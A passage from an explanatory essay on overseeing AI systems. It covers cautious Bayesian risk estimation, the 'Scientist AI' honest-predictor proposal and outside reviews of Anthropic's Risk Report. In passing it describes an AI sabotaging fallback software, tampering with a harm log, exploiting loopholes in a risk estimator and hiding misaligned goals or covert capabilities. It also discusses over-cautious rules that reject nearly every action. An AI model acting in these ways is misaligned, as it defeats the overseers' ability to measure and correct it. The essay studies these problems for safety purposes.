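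One precaution is to leave a random 5% of patients to the doctors alone. While the AI is better by 0.05 per patient, the hospital loses about 25 units over 10,000 patients this way, but it gets an up-to-date estimate of the default's value. None of the theorems address whether this gives the doctors enough practice. The precaution also doesn't help if the default depends on the AI in other ways. For example, if the AI wrote the software that the hospital would fall back on, a hostile AI could have damaged that software in advance.

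### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

When a mistake could be irreversible, an overseer has to estimate the chance of catastrophe before acting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories that all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Following the majority could miss a danger that only the right theory predicts. If the overseer instead uses the highest risk that any of the theories predicts, they can't underestimate the true risk.

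Some hypotheses are much less plausible than others, so the overseer starts with a prior weight on each one and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it keeps. Let p be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the risk estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however many decisions the overseer makes.

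The proof uses the same fact about gamblers as the finite test of a model against a default. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight never rises on average, so there is at most a δ chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value. The true hypothesis remains on the list as long as its weight stays above that level.

Suppose the true hypothesis started with a weight of at least 10% and the overseer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.5%, say 0.4%. The AI proposes an action, and three hypotheses remain.

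| Hypothesis | Current weight | Chance that the action causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The weighted average is 0.31%, so an overseer who tolerated a 1% risk and relied on the average would go ahead. Under the cautious rule, C stays on the list and the overseer refuses. Raising α to 2% would remove C and lower the estimate to 0.1%. But the 95% guarantee would then hold only if the true hypothesis had started with a weight of more than 40%.

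The main advantage of this protection over rules that respond to losses is that it can work before the first catastrophe, because Hypothesis C can predict a disaster that has never happened. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler rule that uses the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. That rule is eventually safe, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, so an overseer could not tell when to start relying on it.

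The drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated ten-option gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high, to imitate a user whose profits conflict with safety. With α close to zero, the cautious rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it sometimes did slightly better than the simple weighted average and sometimes slightly worse.

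Even a version of the system that knew the true hypothesis exploded often, because it was allowed to take any action with a risk of up to 10%. Over 25 actions with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. By the same arithmetic, an overseer who wants less than a 1% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 actions can allow a risk of only about one in a million per action.

The overseer has to trust that the list includes the true hypothesis, or one that predicts the same harm, with a reasonable prior weight. The overseer also has to trust the computation, because exact weights are infeasible to compute for any realistic set of hypotheses and a learned estimate may contain errors. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem to make sure that the AI proposing the actions hasn't found loopholes in the estimator.

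Another difficulty is that the data include only the harm that someone records. Suppose an AI can edit a hospital's log of complications. One hypothesis predicts when complications occur, and another predicts when they appear in the log. The two agree while the log is accurate, so accurate data can't distinguish them, and once the AI tampers with the log, the data favour the second. The proposed remedy is to count tampering as a harm. Both hypotheses are likely to be on the list before the AI first tries to tamper, and the one about actual complications predicts that the attempt would be harmful, so the overseer can refuse it. If an attempt succeeds, the data start to count against the hypothesis that predicted the harm.

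### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The cautious rule needs a predictor to supply the probabilities of harm, and a dishonest one could make any action look safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce a dishonest predictor. Their design, called Scientist AI, differs from ordinary language models in two main ways.

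First, the training data separate facts from claims. A sentence from a website goes in as "this author wrote X", not as X, and the system has to estimate how probable X is. This is meant to let the predictor explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. Second, training must be *consequence-invariant*, which means it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. A separate program then decides whether to release each answer, and withholds it if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much.

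The theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind this filter. Group all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal Bayesian answer. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

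probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, for example, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. In each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C times R, so the average over the bands is also at most C times R. The bound's usefulness depends on how small C and R are. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but haven't measured them.

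They argue that R is small because serious harm needs coordinated errors. To carry out a hidden plan, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger at every step the filter checks, perhaps across many users, while keeping its answers consistent with each other. If a plan needs 20 such errors and a predictor makes each of them independently 5% of the time, the chance of all 20 is about one in 10²⁶. Most slightly inaccurate predictors therefore wouldn't make the combination of errors that a plan needs. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal in favour of the rare predictors that would, so training could favour them only by accident, through some feature that also affects accuracy.

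That calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, but errors often have a common cause. A predictor with one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, will approve all 20 steps of a plan that uses it. The chance of disaster is then the chance that the predictor holds that belief. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues considers harms that require either many errors or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes due to missing data or limited computing power. It therefore doesn't protect an overseer who worries that one ordinary mistake could do irreversible damage.

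The guarantee also depends on several other assumptions:

- The prior and the data must not have been chosen to steer the predictor towards harm.
- Safety is relative to the ideal Bayesian answer. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a perfectly trained predictor won't warn of it.
- The result covers a single predictor, not a group of them, and not an agent that someone builds on top of one.
- The method for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

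Existing systems don't meet the condition on training. Developers commonly train language models on human approval, which rewards an answer for its effect on the person who reads it. The condition also rules out less obvious kinds of selection. A developer who tried ten predictors on real banks and kept the most accurate would probably keep one that had caused a bank run by predicting it. For the same reason, an overseer can't freely combine this approach with rules that reward or replace an AI according to results.

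When a forecast can affect its own outcome, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. In the bank example, it would estimate a 10% chance of failure if 10% is announced and a 99% chance if 99% is announced. The separate program then chooses between the two by a criterion that people can inspect, such as which one does less harm. Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose the government rescues the bank if the forecast is 50% or more, which lowers the chance of failure to 20%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 80%. The program would then choose the forecast closest to the chance of failure it leads to, which is 50% and still 30 points too high.

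All of this means the overseer must trust the developer's account of how they trained the AI, rather than the AI's record. That is an advantage when one failure is too many, because an outsider could in principle inspect the training process before anyone uses the predictor. But C and R are properties of an enormous space of possible predictors, and inspecting the code would not reveal the values of C and R.

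### Accepting a model because it is too weak to do harm

Developers already have to decide without these theorems whether to accept systems that might cause irreversible damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they could use covertly, and that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

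In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

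A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its motives, so limited capability is a sound reason to accept it. But this reason applies only to models that are equally limited. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and an attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The overall risk is 0.005%. If the next model is no better aligned but would succeed 20% of the time, the risk is 1%, or 200 times as high. The overseer could not have foreseen this increase from the first model's clean record, because a model that expects to fail has little reason to try.

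A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on the same argument, citing Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Each new generation of models needs a new argument that it is still too weak, and at some point that claim will be false.

It may be hard to notice when that happens. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November, when the models of 15 July were almost four months old. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's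 early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even for a period of months, and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

An overseer can try to state in advance when it will stop accepting an AI's predictions. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report did something similar when it specified which future models its assessment would cover. Such a limit works only if the overseer can tell when a new model exceeds it, preferably before anyone deploys that model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure.
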